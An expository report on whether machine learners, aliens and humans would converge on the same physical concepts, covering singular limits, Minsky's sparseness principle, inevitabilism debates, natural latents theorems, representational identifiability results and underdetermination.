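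Rosaler (2015), in *"Formal" vs. "Empirical" Approaches to Quantum-Classical Reduction*, uses decoherence to answer Batterman. He distinguishes formal reduction, in which the old theory's mathematics is a special or limiting case of the new theory's, from empirical reduction, which requires only that the new theory describe real systems at least as well wherever the old one describes them well. A quantum description of a golf ball that includes its contact with air and light can closely match the ball's Newtonian path with $\hbar$ at its actual value. Singular limits may obstruct formal reduction, but they give no reason to think that quantum mechanics describes golf balls inaccurately.

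Steeger and Feintzeig also object to Batterman's view on formal grounds. They define the quantities of classical mechanics using only quantum theory and the way its quantities change with scale. Their results on how those classical quantities change over time are preliminary. If the approach fully succeeds, any learner that has mastered quantum mechanics can define classical concepts, whether or not it has any use for them.

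### Stakenborg's argument against convergence

In 2026 Margot Stakenborg used these difficulties to argue that we should not expect machines to converge on one picture of the world. She was arguing against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and the related view that nature has abstractions most learners will find. On her account, physics is a patchwork of theories that each work at a certain scale, connected by singular limits. The Newtonian limit of general relativity, for example, was not well defined until physicists built Newton-Cartan theory. More data from more scales might therefore leave a learner with a patchwork too. A system that describes light as rays cannot reach a wave description by a smooth change, and will need new concepts in between. She makes a separate argument, based on shared training data, about what present networks have in common.

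Her argument is more persuasive about concepts than about the world. Singular limits separate ray optics from wave optics, but wave optics covers both domains, so someone could use it everywhere without a patchwork of theories. Physicists need both theories partly because calculating with waves is laborious. Boiling is similar. Thermodynamics describes it as a sudden jump, whereas in statistical mechanics a finite number of molecules never gives a true discontinuity. Palacios reports that many philosophers reply that a large finite number gives behaviour close enough to a jump to explain what people see. So a singular limit is compatible with a single underlying theory. Stakenborg replies that such a theory may not exist. Physicists do lack one that unites gravity with quantum mechanics, but that is weak evidence that none can be found.

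Stakenborg has a stronger case for doubting that every capable learner would rediscover the parts of physics people find natural. A gas of molecules and a gas of light both have a temperature, but no single microscopic property corresponds to it in both. A learner that worked entirely at the microscopic scale could predict both gases correctly without grouping them together. Stakenborg accepts that convergence may well hold across many domains at the human scale, so her disagreement with the realist is mostly about learners that work far outside that scale.

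### What better predictions would guarantee

Suppose a machine predicts at least as well as human physics wherever people have tested it. Let $x$ be the true value of some measured quantity, $p_H$ the human prediction and $p_M$ the machine's. If the human error is at most $e$, so is the machine's, and

$$|p_H - p_M| \le |p_H - x| + |x - p_M| \le 2e.$$

If astronomers can measure the position of Mars to within one second of arc, and both the machine's theory and human physics fit those measurements, their predictions differ by at most two seconds. An accurate machine theory must therefore match human physics numerically wherever human physics is well tested, which amounts to Rosaler's empirical reduction. As with agreement about the light that glass reflects, this match would not favour convergent realism over incommensurability, because any accurate theory would show it.

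The guarantee does not cover untested conditions or the quantities a machine uses to reach its answer. In 1956 John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed a definition of reduction that requires only that the new theory account for the old one's observations with greater systematic power. Palacios notes that the oxygen theory reduces phlogiston chemistry in this sense. A machine could likewise discard mass, as Lavoisier discarded phlogiston, and still predict everything that mass had helped people predict.

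The question of a limit may not even have a clear meaning for a trained network. Its weights contain no symbol for $c$ or $\hbar$ that researchers could send to infinity or zero. Researchers can instead test the network on slower and slower bodies and fit a simple formula to its outputs. They would find $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, but they would have found the same formula in the network's training measurements, so this reveals nothing about how the network works. To find a counterpart of mass, they would have to look inside the network, as researchers have done for force in networks trained on orbits. The training data may also be too coarse to favour Einstein's theory over Newton's. Many networks calculate with about seven significant digits or fewer, and the two theories' values for a satellite's kinetic energy differ only in the tenth.

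A written theory is easier to examine. People could try to define their own terms inside it, as Steeger and Feintzeig define classical quantities inside quantum mechanics. If they succeeded, human concepts would have a translation into the machine's language, but this would not give the machine's concepts a translation into ours. Newton's $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$ is the leading term of Einstein's energy, and it is also the leading term of

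$$-\frac{1}{2}mc^2\ln\left(1 - \frac{v^2}{c^2}\right),$$

and of endlessly many other formulas. Experiments with fast particles rule this one out, but nothing in Newton's formula does. Someone who knew that a machine's theory had Newton's as its limit would know where to begin reading it, and would still have to learn the rest.

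## Whether extraterrestrials would share human science

Einstein had studied Newton's theory before he replaced it, so some of the continuity between their theories may come from his education. An extraterrestrial scientist would live in the same universe but would not have read our books. Christiaan Huygens's speculations about life and learning on other planets were published in 1698, and many physicists since have expected alien science to match ours because they think one world allows only one science. Nobody has any data on this, but the debate is about how much of a learner's science comes from the universe and how much from the learner's history, and the same question arises about machines.

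### Minsky's search through simple machines

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field of artificial intelligence, argued that people and aliens could converse because they would think in similar ways. He reasoned that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, so any intelligence needs symbols for objects, causes and goals. He also proposed the sparseness principle, which holds that some ideas are far simpler than anything else that could do the same job, so almost any search will find them first.

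Minsky's evidence came from an experiment with Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. He and his student Daniel Bobrow wrote out the possible tables one by one and examined the first few thousand machines. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most repeated the same steps for ever. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly lengthened a string of symbols by one. Minsky saw this as the beginning of arithmetic. He thought that other ways of counting appear only in far more complicated machines, so a developing mind would discover ordinary counting long before any alternative.

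Arithmetic is also hard to change slightly. If someone drops the number 4 and says that 2 + 2 = 5, then 5, 7 and 9 all have to be even, and making the other sums consistent leads back to the old numbers under new names. If someone decides that 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 equals 0 and 4 + 5 = 3. A system like that, with 12 in place of 6, works for the hours on a clock but not for counting sheep.

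Minsky overstated this rigidity in one case. As a schoolboy he tried to invent numbers with three signs instead of plus and minus, failed, and concluded that none exist. But the units $1$, $\omega$ and $\omega^2$ give such a system if $\omega^3 = 1$ and $1 + \omega + \omega^2 = 0$. One of each adds up to zero, as a plus and a minus do in ordinary arithmetic. Because $\omega + \omega^2 = -1$, the system still contains the ordinary whole numbers, which supports his larger claim.

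The experiment with Turing machines is weaker evidence than it looks, and Minsky called his own arguments "very weak". Turing modelled his machines on a person calculating with pencil and paper, and a mind with other basic operations might try ideas in a different order. The difference is limited, because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translation program of fixed length. But that program could easily be longer than the tiny rule tables in Minsky's search, so the limit does not guarantee a similar order for ideas this simple.

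### A language that starts from arithmetic

If aliens can count, people could try to teach them a language that begins with numbers. Lancelot Hogben outlined one in a 1952 lecture to the British Interplanetary Society, described in CosmicOS's *Astraglossa* (2014). In 1960 the mathematician Hans Freudenthal published a much fuller one, Lincos. His lessons begin with runs of radio pulses. In many examples, a new signal appears between a longer run and a shorter one, until the receivers can guess that it means "greater than". The lessons then cover logic and the measurement of time, followed by conversations in which one character sets another an equation and marks the answer good or bad.

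Lincos is a course rather than a translation, and it teaches through examples instead of definitions, as Kuhn thought physics students learn "force". Its weakness is that any example can be interpreted in more than one way. "Greater than" is the simplest reading of the first lessons, and Minsky expected sparseness to let receivers understand the logic, mathematics and physics. The conversations are harder to interpret. In one, Freudenthal has a character answer 10/4, which is correct but is judged "bad" because 5/2 is in lowest terms. Nothing about the universe makes 5/2 better than 10/4, so here the receivers have to learn a human preference.

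Real messages have used the same method. The Cosmic Call, which astronomers transmitted to nearby stars in 1999, covers arithmetic, exponents, algebra and geometry before it reaches chemistry on page 6 and mass on page 7, according to the guide *A message to the aliens*. Designers also make assumptions about the receivers' bodies. In *Communications Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, the American cryptologist Lambros Callimahos supposed that all higher forms of life have sight or an equivalent, which would let people send pictures.

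### The same laws or a different science

In *Sokal's Hoax*, the physicist Steven Weinberg (1996) argued for convergence. If people ever find intelligent creatures on a distant planet and translate their scientific works, he wrote, "we will find that we and they have discovered the same laws." He thought physical laws are real in the way rocks are, unlike the rules of baseball, which people made up, and that only the language used to state the laws is a social product. He did not think present laws are exact. Later physicists such as Oliver Heaviside gave Maxwell's equations their modern form, and the equations hold only for weak, slowly varying fields, but Weinberg expected them to survive indefinitely within that range.

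Weinberg's prediction applies only after people have translated the aliens' works, and a defender of incommensurability doubts that they could. His other evidence was that physicists of every nation, race and gender understand the laws in the same way. He denied that this reflects Western influence or scientific authority, arguing that authority counts for very little inside physics. He may be right about authority, but people who learn from the same textbooks can agree without deferring to anybody.

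In *Extraterrestrial Science*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that science comes from an interaction between nature and the beings who investigate it. Inquirers with different bodies, surroundings and societies would therefore develop a different science, which he presumed would be as inaccessible to us as the science of the remote future. In *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science* (1987), he wrote that their science would differ from ours in how it is formulated, what it is about and which concepts it uses. He still counted himself a realist of a kind, because alien and human science would deal with the same world.

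Two invented cases show how surroundings might shape science. *Xenology* describes astronomers at two longitudes on Mercury who would build very different cosmologies. At some longitudes the sun can rise, sink back and rise again, while at others it stops overhead and briefly reverses. Greg Keaton's *Science is indeed special* (2017) imagines a cold, dark planet whose microscopic inhabitants see single photons and feel single atoms. They experience only sudden jumps and do not think of time as flowing continuously.

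The astronomers on Mercury would disagree only until they compared observations, since one account of the planet's spin and orbit explains what both saw. Keaton's creatures might start with quantum jumps and discover Newton's mechanics late, as an approximation for things too large to interest them, but their physics could still contain ours. Rescher's argument is therefore strongest about which subjects aliens would study. A species in a deep ocean might know a great deal about currents and nothing about planets without contradicting human science. Cases like these give less support to his claim that aliens would form other concepts of the same things.

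### Whether successful physics could have gone otherwise

Philosophers have had a version of this dispute about human history. Hacking (2000), in *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?*, asked whether any successful investigation of roughly the same subject would at least implicitly contain the same correct results. Inevitabilists think it would, while contingentists think an equally successful science could have reached results incompatible with ours.

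Hacking's leading example of a contingentist was Andrew Pickering, who argued in *Constructing Quarks* (1984) that particle physics could have flourished without quarks. According to Trizio's *Scientific realism and the contingency of the history of science*, Pickering thought that physicists adjust their theories, instruments and reading of the data until all of them work together, a result he called a robust fit. If several such fits are possible, the evidence does not force physicists to adopt the one they have, because they decide what counts as evidence as they make these adjustments.

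Critics challenge contingentists to produce an alternative science. James Cushing came closest to doing so. In 1952 the physicist David Bohm published a version of quantum mechanics that makes the same predictions as the standard one but gives every particle a definite position at all times. Cushing argued in 1994 that physicists could have worked it out in the 1920s, and that it might then have become the orthodox theory. Bohm's version is a real alternative account of what exists, but it shares its mathematics with the standard theory, so a structural realist could accept Cushing's argument with little change to their position.

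Inevitabilists also face a difficulty, which Kinzel's *State of the field* illustrates with Hacking's example of the speed of light. They want to say that any careful investigator would have found 186,000 miles per second, but the first calculations, by Ole Römer in the seventeenth century, gave about 140,000. An inevitabilist can answer that Römer lacked modern instruments. But then the claim is that anyone who used our techniques without mistakes would get our answer, which Hacking thought close to a tautology.

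Scientists reaching the same result would be better evidence of convergence if they had worked independently. Three botanists are supposed to have rediscovered Mendel's laws of heredity separately in 1900, but the historian Gregory Radick found that they had common influences and had all known of Mendel's work at earlier stages. *Measure for Measure* extends the point to simultaneous discoveries in general, since scientists who share background knowledge are likely to reach the same results whether or not other routes exist.

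Kinzel doubts that any evidence could settle the dispute. If two mature sciences failed to agree, an inevitabilist could ask for more time, and if they did agree, a contingentist could say that reconciling them had changed both. This argument holds for people determined to keep their position, but most others would change their minds considerably if they encountered a physics that worked as well as ours and had nothing like quarks.

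Trizio uses alien particle physics to distinguish two kinds of inevitabilism. Under weak inevitabilism, aliens might have an equally successful physics quite unlike ours, which humans could never have reached from where they started. Under strong inevitabilism, any particle physics as successful as ours must be much like it, and one that contradicts ours must be either less or more advanced.

### Whiteson and Warner's four factors

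The physicist Daniel Whiteson and the cartoonist Andy Warner brought these questions to a general audience in a 2025 book. In *Aliens might not have the same physics as us*, Whiteson accepts that the same laws seem to hold everywhere. People worked out the second law of thermodynamics with early engines and flasks of gas, and it also holds for black holes that merge more than a billion light-years away. But he denies that everyone must discover these laws. The string theorist Thomas van Riet, by contrast, told readers that he has no doubt that aliens will discover string theory.

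In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake proposed estimating the number of civilisations people might hear from by multiplying a string of factors. In an interview, The Planetary Society's *Do Aliens Speak Physics?* (2025), Whiteson explains how he and Warner extended the equation:

$$N_{\text{shared}} = N_{\text{aliens}} \times f_{\text{science}} \times f_{\text{communication}} \times f_{\text{questions}} \times f_{\text{answers}}.$$

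The new factors are the fractions of civilisations that do science, can reach mutual understanding with us, ask similar questions and arrive at similar answers. If each were 0.9, about two thirds of the civilisations would share our science, and if each were 0.5, one in sixteen would. Nobody knows these values. *If you met an alien, what would you say to it?* (Hamish Johnston, 2025) describes the last factor differently, as the chance that human science would benefit from the answers. The difference matters because answers identical to ours would be easy to follow but would teach us nothing.

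The factor for science is the least familiar. In *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?*, an extract from the book, Whiteson and Warner point out that smiths made excellent swords and bakers made bread without knowing what happened inside the metal or the dough. Aliens might likewise cross the galaxy without knowing why their technology works. Whiteson and Warner think people should hope that aliens share their wish to understand.

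### What carries over to machines

Language models learn from human writing, so their physics would overlap with ours even if Weinberg were wrong that extraterrestrials would discover the same laws. Shared sources could also explain, on a smaller scale, why the botanists of 1900 agreed on Mendel's laws, and why networks trained on much the same text come to agree. Even weak inevitabilism predicts that a machine trained on human records will reach results like ours, because it starts from our history. Only a learner with a different starting point could test strong inevitabilism.

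Machines also lack human bodies, although a model trained on text learns a good deal about bodily experience from human writing. It learns the word "heavy" from people who have carried things. A system trained only on particle detector readings would be closer to Keaton's creatures and would have no particular reason to start from solid objects.

Minsky argued that minds need the concept of an object because a scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets of features, far too many to learn about one at a time. A computer that checked a trillion subsets a second would get through them in 19 minutes, but with 100 features it would need about 40 billion years. Greater speed therefore only postpones the need to group features, and a much faster learner should still have something like objects. Its objects may differ from ours, since a learner that can track more features may draw the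 boundaries elsewhere.

Minsky expected sparseness to fail for complicated ideas, which can take many forms. He also conceded that his arguments might cover only the early stages of mental evolution, and that people might be unable to communicate with beings who had gone far beyond them. His assurance that different minds would share concepts is therefore weakest for the machine learners considered in this report.

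Whiteson and Warner's smiths are a good comparison for networks that predict well without a theory anyone can state. But people can examine a machine much more closely than they could a distant civilisation. *Algorithmic communication with extraterrestrial intelligence* recommends sending programs instead of fixed pictures, so that receivers can run them and see how the results change. Anyone with a copy of a network can already do this, and can also alter its parts.

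### What a case without data can establish

The ocean species thought experiment shows that a law can hold everywhere without everyone finding it. Because the example would work even if no such species existed, it is not evidence of how common such species are.

Human science is the only example available, and it would contain the laws humans found whether those laws were inevitable or a rare accident. Their discovery is therefore not evidence for either side. Ian Kidd (2015), in *Inevitability, contingency, and epistemic humility*, argues that inevitabilists overestimate what people can know. The same caution applies to anyone who is sure that a physics without quarks would have done as well. Alex Aylward, in *Against Defaultism and Towards Localism in the Contingency/Inevitability Conversation*, thinks neither inevitability nor contingency should be the default and that philosophers should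 argue about particular results. When results are judged separately, the case for convergence is strong for counting and much weaker for quarks.

Researchers could run part of the experiment by training a machine only on raw measurements. But people would still choose the instruments and decide what to record, so Rescher would say that the measurements partly reflect a human point of view.

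## Theorems on when one learner's concepts translate into another's

Two learners can take the same measurements and make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden quantities. In *Natural Latents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell prove conditions under which one learner's hidden quantity must determine the other's. Wentworth had earlier proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that a limited set of high-level concepts summarises the physical world well, that most capable learners will arrive at roughly these concepts, and that people already use many of them. This is close to convergent realism. The theorems make part of the hypothesis precise, but they do not show that it is true.

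### Two learners with the same predictions

Two learners, Alice and Bob, have data in two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as readings from two places or two times. They assign the same probability to every combination of readings, so no observation could favour one model over the other. Each also explains the data with a latent variable, $\Lambda_A$ for Alice and $\Lambda_B$ for Bob, which is normally a quantity that neither can observe directly. Alice's latent translates into Bob's terms if the value of $\Lambda_B$ determines the value of $\Lambda_A$. Alice wants a guarantee that it does, whatever latent Bob has chosen.

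Whether she can have one depends on two conditions:

- **Mediation.** For anyone who knows the value of the latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so one part gives no further help in predicting the other.
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out the value of the latent.

Wentworth and Lorell require each learner's latent to satisfy mediation, because a good explanation should account for everything the parts of the data have in common. A latent that also satisfies redundancy is a natural latent.

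Their main example is temperature. In a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, the two parts of the data are the motions of the molecules in two small, well-separated regions. If the molecules in one region move fast on average, those in the other probably do too. Temperature explains this link, and someone who knows it learns almost nothing more about one region by studying the other. Measuring the molecules in either region is also enough to calculate the temperature, with a typical error of about 3 parts in 100,000 for a billion molecules. Both conditions therefore hold almost exactly.

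### Why a mediator fixes every redundant quantity

The central theorem is that a latent satisfying mediation determines any quantity satisfying redundancy. Let $\Lambda$ be the mediator and $\Lambda'$ the redundant quantity. Redundancy means that one can calculate $\Lambda'$ from either part, so

$$\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. Given the value of $\Lambda$, the two parts are independent, and so are $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$. But these two are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies. For each value of $\Lambda$, then, $\Lambda'$ has just one possible value.

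Bob may therefore describe the gas by its total energy or by a list of a thousand numbers, and his latent will determine the temperature as long as it accounts for everything the two regions share. If Alice and Bob each have a natural latent for the same two parts, each latent determines the other, so they have the same concept under different names.

Real cases are approximate, so the theorem needs a version that allows for error. Let $H(A \mid B)$ be the uncertainty about $A$, in bits, that remains for someone who knows $B$. It is 0 if $B$ settles $A$, and 1 if $A$ is a fair coin toss unrelated to $B$. Let $I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda)$ be the information that the two parts still carry about each other for someone who knows $\Lambda$, which is 0 when mediation is exact. Then

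$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2).$$

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Someone tosses it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Unless the bias is close to one half, the same side nearly always comes up more often in both batches. On average, knowing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first. Any latent that fully explains the link between the batches, such as the bias itself, must therefore leave at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty, on average, about the more common side in the first batch.

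### Why only natural latents carry the guarantee

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his latent, which trivially satisfies mediation because $X_2$ cannot help predict $X_1$ once $X_1$ is known. He could also use $X_2$. If Alice's latent has to follow from whatever Bob chooses, it has to follow from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition. So a latent that satisfies mediation but not redundancy can fail to translate.

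Two unreliable sensors show how it fails. Each displays 0 or 1, equally often. Both show 0 in 45 per cent of cases, both show 1 in 45 per cent, and each kind of mismatch occurs in 5 per cent. Several models predict exactly these figures.

| Learner | Latent | How the model explains the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | The first reading | The second sensor copies the first and errs 10% of the time |
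| Bob | The second reading | The first sensor copies the second and errs 10% of the time |
| A third learner | A hidden state | Both sensors report the state, and each errs 5.3% of the time |

Someone who knows Bob's latent can guess Alice's with 90 per cent accuracy, and the remaining uncertainty is

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

The loss is the same in the other direction, since the third learner's hidden state leaves 0.30 bits of uncertainty about either reading. No exact natural latent exists here, because all four combinations of readings occur. Only a constant is certain to have the same value when computed from either sensor, and a constant cannot explain why the sensors usually agree.

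More sensors would make translation easier. Suppose each side had three, all reporting the hidden state with the same 5.3 per cent error. Either set of three would leave about 0.05 bits of uncertainty about the state. By the inequality above, any latent that explained the link between the two sets would leave at most about 0.09 bits. Redundancy can therefore arise when one fact has many observable effects.

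Bob cannot calculate Alice's latent from his own, but he can describe it as "the first reading" because they share a vocabulary for observations. Alice and Bob are therefore not incommensurable in Kuhn's sense. Feyerabend denied that rival general theories share such a vocabulary. The theorems assume one, so they cannot be used to answer his objection.

### Agreeing on the parts, and having something to find

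Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the data. Suppose four coins lie in a row, and the first and third always match while the others land independently. If Alice puts the first two coins in one part and the last two in the other, the face shared by the first and third coins is a natural latent. If Bob puts the first and third coins in one part and the other two in the other, his parts are independent and he needs no latent. Likewise, a machine that divided the world into unfamiliar parts could have no need for a concept that is natural under our division.

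Not every set of data has a natural latent. An exact one exists only if the parts of the data are independent given some quantity that each part determines with certainty. Wentworth and Lorell expect good approximate ones where something lasts while everything around it gets scrambled, as the energy of an isolated gas does. The colour of a bicycle is another candidate, since many small patches of a photograph each show it.

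According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, much of the world is like this. Wentworth and Lorell support the hypothesis by arguing that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out the likely things for it to mean. They also argue that a learner with limited capacity will tend to use natural latents because these are the smallest mediators. Both points are plausible, but neither follows from the theorems. Babies also share human brains and surroundings, so their success is weak evidence about other kinds of learner.

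### When one learner predicts better

The theorem assumes that two learners agree on every prediction, which people and a more capable machine presumably would not. However, the proof that a mediator determines a redundant quantity uses only one set of probabilities, and these can be the accurate ones. If the machine's latent explains everything that the two parts of the data really share, and people can in fact read a quantity off either part, then the latent must determine that quantity, however mistaken the rest of people's theory is.

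Chemists who thought heat was a fluid could measure the same temperature in two parts of a gas. To explain why the measurements agreed, the later theory of molecular motion had to account for temperature, but it did not need the fluid. This helps explain why the agreement among Perrin's values for the size of atoms was such good evidence that later theories would keep atoms. Under the theorem, a later theory that explains such agreement must keep the quantity the measurements share, but it may differ on what it is a quantity of, much as structural realists would expect.

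The guarantee does not hold in reverse. Suppose a gas contains a trace of helium in the same proportion everywhere, and people model it as pure. A machine that predicts better has a latent covering both temperature and composition. That latent determines the temperature, but people cannot work out the composition from the temperature alone, so they would have to learn about the helium separately.

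This gives a rough criterion for which human concepts a better predictor should keep. If a breathing test and a blood test each settled whether a patient had asthma, any system that explained why the two results go together would have to separate patients with asthma from those without it. If the tests agreed only 90 per cent of the time, the system could group patients differently. Researchers can apply the criterion using the data alone, without looking inside the machine. A concept that fails it may still survive, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will.

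### When training fixes a network's representation

Other theorems compare neural networks directly. They concern identifiability, which means that the data and the training objective fix a network's representations up to some simple transformation. The best-known result covers language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and many image classifiers. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, set it out for networks that compare the representation of an input, $f(x)$, with a vector $g(y)$ for each possible output $y$, where both are lists of $M$ numbers. The probability of $y$ is proportional to $e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}$, so for any reference output $y_0$

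$$\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y_0 \mid x) = f(x)\cdot\bigl(g(y) - g(y_0)\bigr).$$

If a second network makes exactly the same predictions, the left-hand side is the same for both. Choose $M$ outputs and let the difference vectors $g(y)-g(y_0)$ be the columns of a matrix $L$, with $L'$ the matching matrix for the second network. Then $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$, and if $L$ is invertible,

$$f(x) = A f'(x), \qquad A = (L^\top)^{-1}L'^\top.$$

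The two networks' representations therefore differ only by a fixed linear map. If a linear formula can read sentiment from one network's representations, some linear formula can read it from the other's. The result requires the vectors $f(x)$ and $g(y)-g(y_0)$ to point in enough different directions to span the whole space. This condition is easy to meet for a model such as GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer numbers in each representation.

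The proof covers only the last layer before the output. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends it to earlier layers, up to a rotation, a reflection or a shift, and some error. If the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most $1+L$ (here $L$ is a number, not the matrix above), the error is at most a constant times $\sqrt{2L+L^2}$. The error is zero when distances are preserved, but for $L = 0.1$ the square root is already 0.46, and Nelson and colleagues admit that the condition is hard to test. They also compared two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. After the best linear map, the average mismatch was 13 per cent of the width of the space that the representations occupied. They call this excellent alignment, though a mismatch of that size could still include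 real differences.

Nelson and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of identifiability. A representation is statistically identifiable if every training run leads to the same one, and structurally identifiable if that one matches the hidden factors that produced the data. Convergent realists need structural identifiability, because networks could all agree on a wrong representation. To prove it, Nelson and colleagues assume that the true factors are independent of one another, do not follow a bell curve, and produce the data in a way that roughly preserves distances. Pictures of a white square sliding sideways fit the last assumption, because each equal step changes an equal number of pixels. Nobody knows whether the factors behind human language meet these assumptions.

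### Predictions that are nearly equal

Separately trained networks almost never make identical predictions, so it matters whether the linear result still holds when their predictions differ slightly. Nielsen and colleagues prove that it can fail even when the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of difference, is small. The KL divergence is the average extra log loss from using one model's probabilities when the other's are correct, and training a language model amounts to reducing this divergence between the data's distribution and the model's.

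In one construction, the vectors $g(y)$ for the possible answers $y$ point in different directions, and the representation of each input lies closest to the vector for its correct answer. A second model shuffles which answer has which direction. Both models give the correct answer almost all the probability, so how they divide the remainder among the wrong answers hardly affects their predictions. As the vectors grow from length 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the models' predictions falls from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a measure of linear similarity, on which 1 is a perfect match, stays near 0.001.

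Trained networks can show a similar pattern. Nielsen and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice. In one network the representations of trucks lay between those of cars and ships, and in the other between those of cars and horses. The networks performed about equally well, but the KL divergence between them was 1.1, so their predictions were not nearly equal. The representations had only two dimensions, which limits how many neighbours each category can have. The experiment shows that equal performance does not guarantee similar representations, but it provides little evidence about how often large models differ in this way.

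Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, show that a stricter measure does work. It compares the scores that networks compute before turning them into probabilities, so it also counts differences among unlikely answers. If these scores are close, the representations are close to linearly related. A small KL divergence guarantees close scores only if no answer is too improbable. If every probability is at least $\tau$, the squared distance between the scores can be as large as

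$$\frac{4(\ln\tau)^2}{\tau}$$

times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens $\tau$ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. No realistic training run would bring the KL divergence low enough for this to guarantee anything.

The same paper tests whether human concepts survive when one network learns to copy another. Researchers trained a teacher network on pictures of birds so that a linear formula could read off both the species and an attribute such as crest colour, then trained student networks to copy its outputs. Students trained with the KL divergence identified species at least as well as the teacher, but a linear formula could read off their attributes barely better than chance. Students trained to match the teacher's scores kept most of the attributes, though one group was still 17 percentage points below the teacher. A network can thus match another's accuracy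 and still lose a concept that people care about. However, these students represented each picture with only ten numbers, and a larger network might have kept the attribute.

*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that a language model with the best possible next-token probabilities can still vary internally in directions that its final step ignores. The spanning condition rules out such directions. Where they exist, good next-token prediction gives no guarantee about what happens when the model feeds its internal state back to itself for several steps instead of writing out text.

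### Rare events

Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studies learners that act on a changing world and make nearly equal predictions. He models a learner's picture of the world as a system with hidden states that takes in actions and puts out observations. When the hidden states are unrestricted, he finds a simple pattern of behaviour for which the systems that could produce it have no common core, even approximately.

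If each system is the smallest that can produce its behaviour using linear operations, systems that behave similarly enough can be translated into a common system, with an error proportional to the difference in their behaviour. Cifuentes suspects that neural networks favour linear systems of this kind, but says that no experiment has yet found one inside a modern network.

He also considers systems whose hidden state carries no information about the future beyond what past observations already give. Two such systems can differ by less than one part in a thousand in their overall predictions, yet any translation between them has an error of at least one half on a scale from 0 to 1. This happens because the systems may behave quite differently after an improbable sequence of observations, when one of them reaches a state that has no counterpart in the other. Newton's and Einstein's theories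 differ in this way, with a black hole as the rare case, and two machines that look alike on ordinary tests could too. Translation is possible if the predictions stay close after every sequence, however unlikely.

### From a rule to a usable translation

Even where these theorems apply, they prove only that a rule exists, and the rule may be useless to people. A 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes determines both primes, but no publicly known method could find them in a reasonable time. Similarly, a machine's latent could determine the temperature of a gas without giving people a practical way to calculate it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that learners would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

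The identifiability theorems are easier to use in this respect, because a linear map is simple and researchers can estimate it from examples. But they relate networks of the same general kind, and nobody has shown that this kind includes human minds. The natural latents theorem is better for comparing people with machines because it makes no assumption about how either one works.

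## Different models that fit the same data equally well

Alice, Bob and the third learner explained the readings of two sensors in different ways, and no further reading from those sensors could favour one explanation over another. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence fits two or more rival theories equally well. If it is common, a machine could match the predictions of human science using quite different concepts. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about how common it is in science, and computer scientists have recently begun to count the rival models for particular sets of data.

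### Why evidence can leave a choice open

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in the early twentieth century that scientists never test a hypothesis by itself. A prediction also depends on assumptions about instruments and surroundings, so a failed prediction shows only that something in the group is wrong. When Léon Foucault found that light travels faster in air than in water, most physicists took this to refute the theory that light consists of particles. Duhem thought they could have kept the particles and changed other parts of the theory. Astronomers faced a similar choice when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. They kept Newton's theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune in 1846. They tried the same strategy when Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, but the planet they proposed did not exist.

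The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point to all knowledge. He held that people can keep any belief if they change enough of their others, including their logic. Laudan objected that a revision can be possible without being reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* replies that Quine thought people could also revise their standards for which changes are reasonable. A machine with different standards might therefore respond to the same failed prediction by changing a different part of its theory.

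Underdetermination can also arise when no prediction has failed. The line $y = x$ passes through the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and so does

$$y = x + k\,x(x-1)(x-2)$$

for every value of $k$. If a new measurement gives $y = 3$ at $x = 3$, only $k = 0$ survives, but infinitely many more complicated curves pass through all four points. Bas van Fraassen gave a physical example in *The Scientific Image* (1980). Newton's laws make the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity, so no observation could tell Newton which was true.

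### Whether ties last

In 1991 Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that nobody can assume two theories that make the same predictions today will always do so. New instruments extend what people can observe. Theories also yield predictions only with the help of other assumptions, and those assumptions change.

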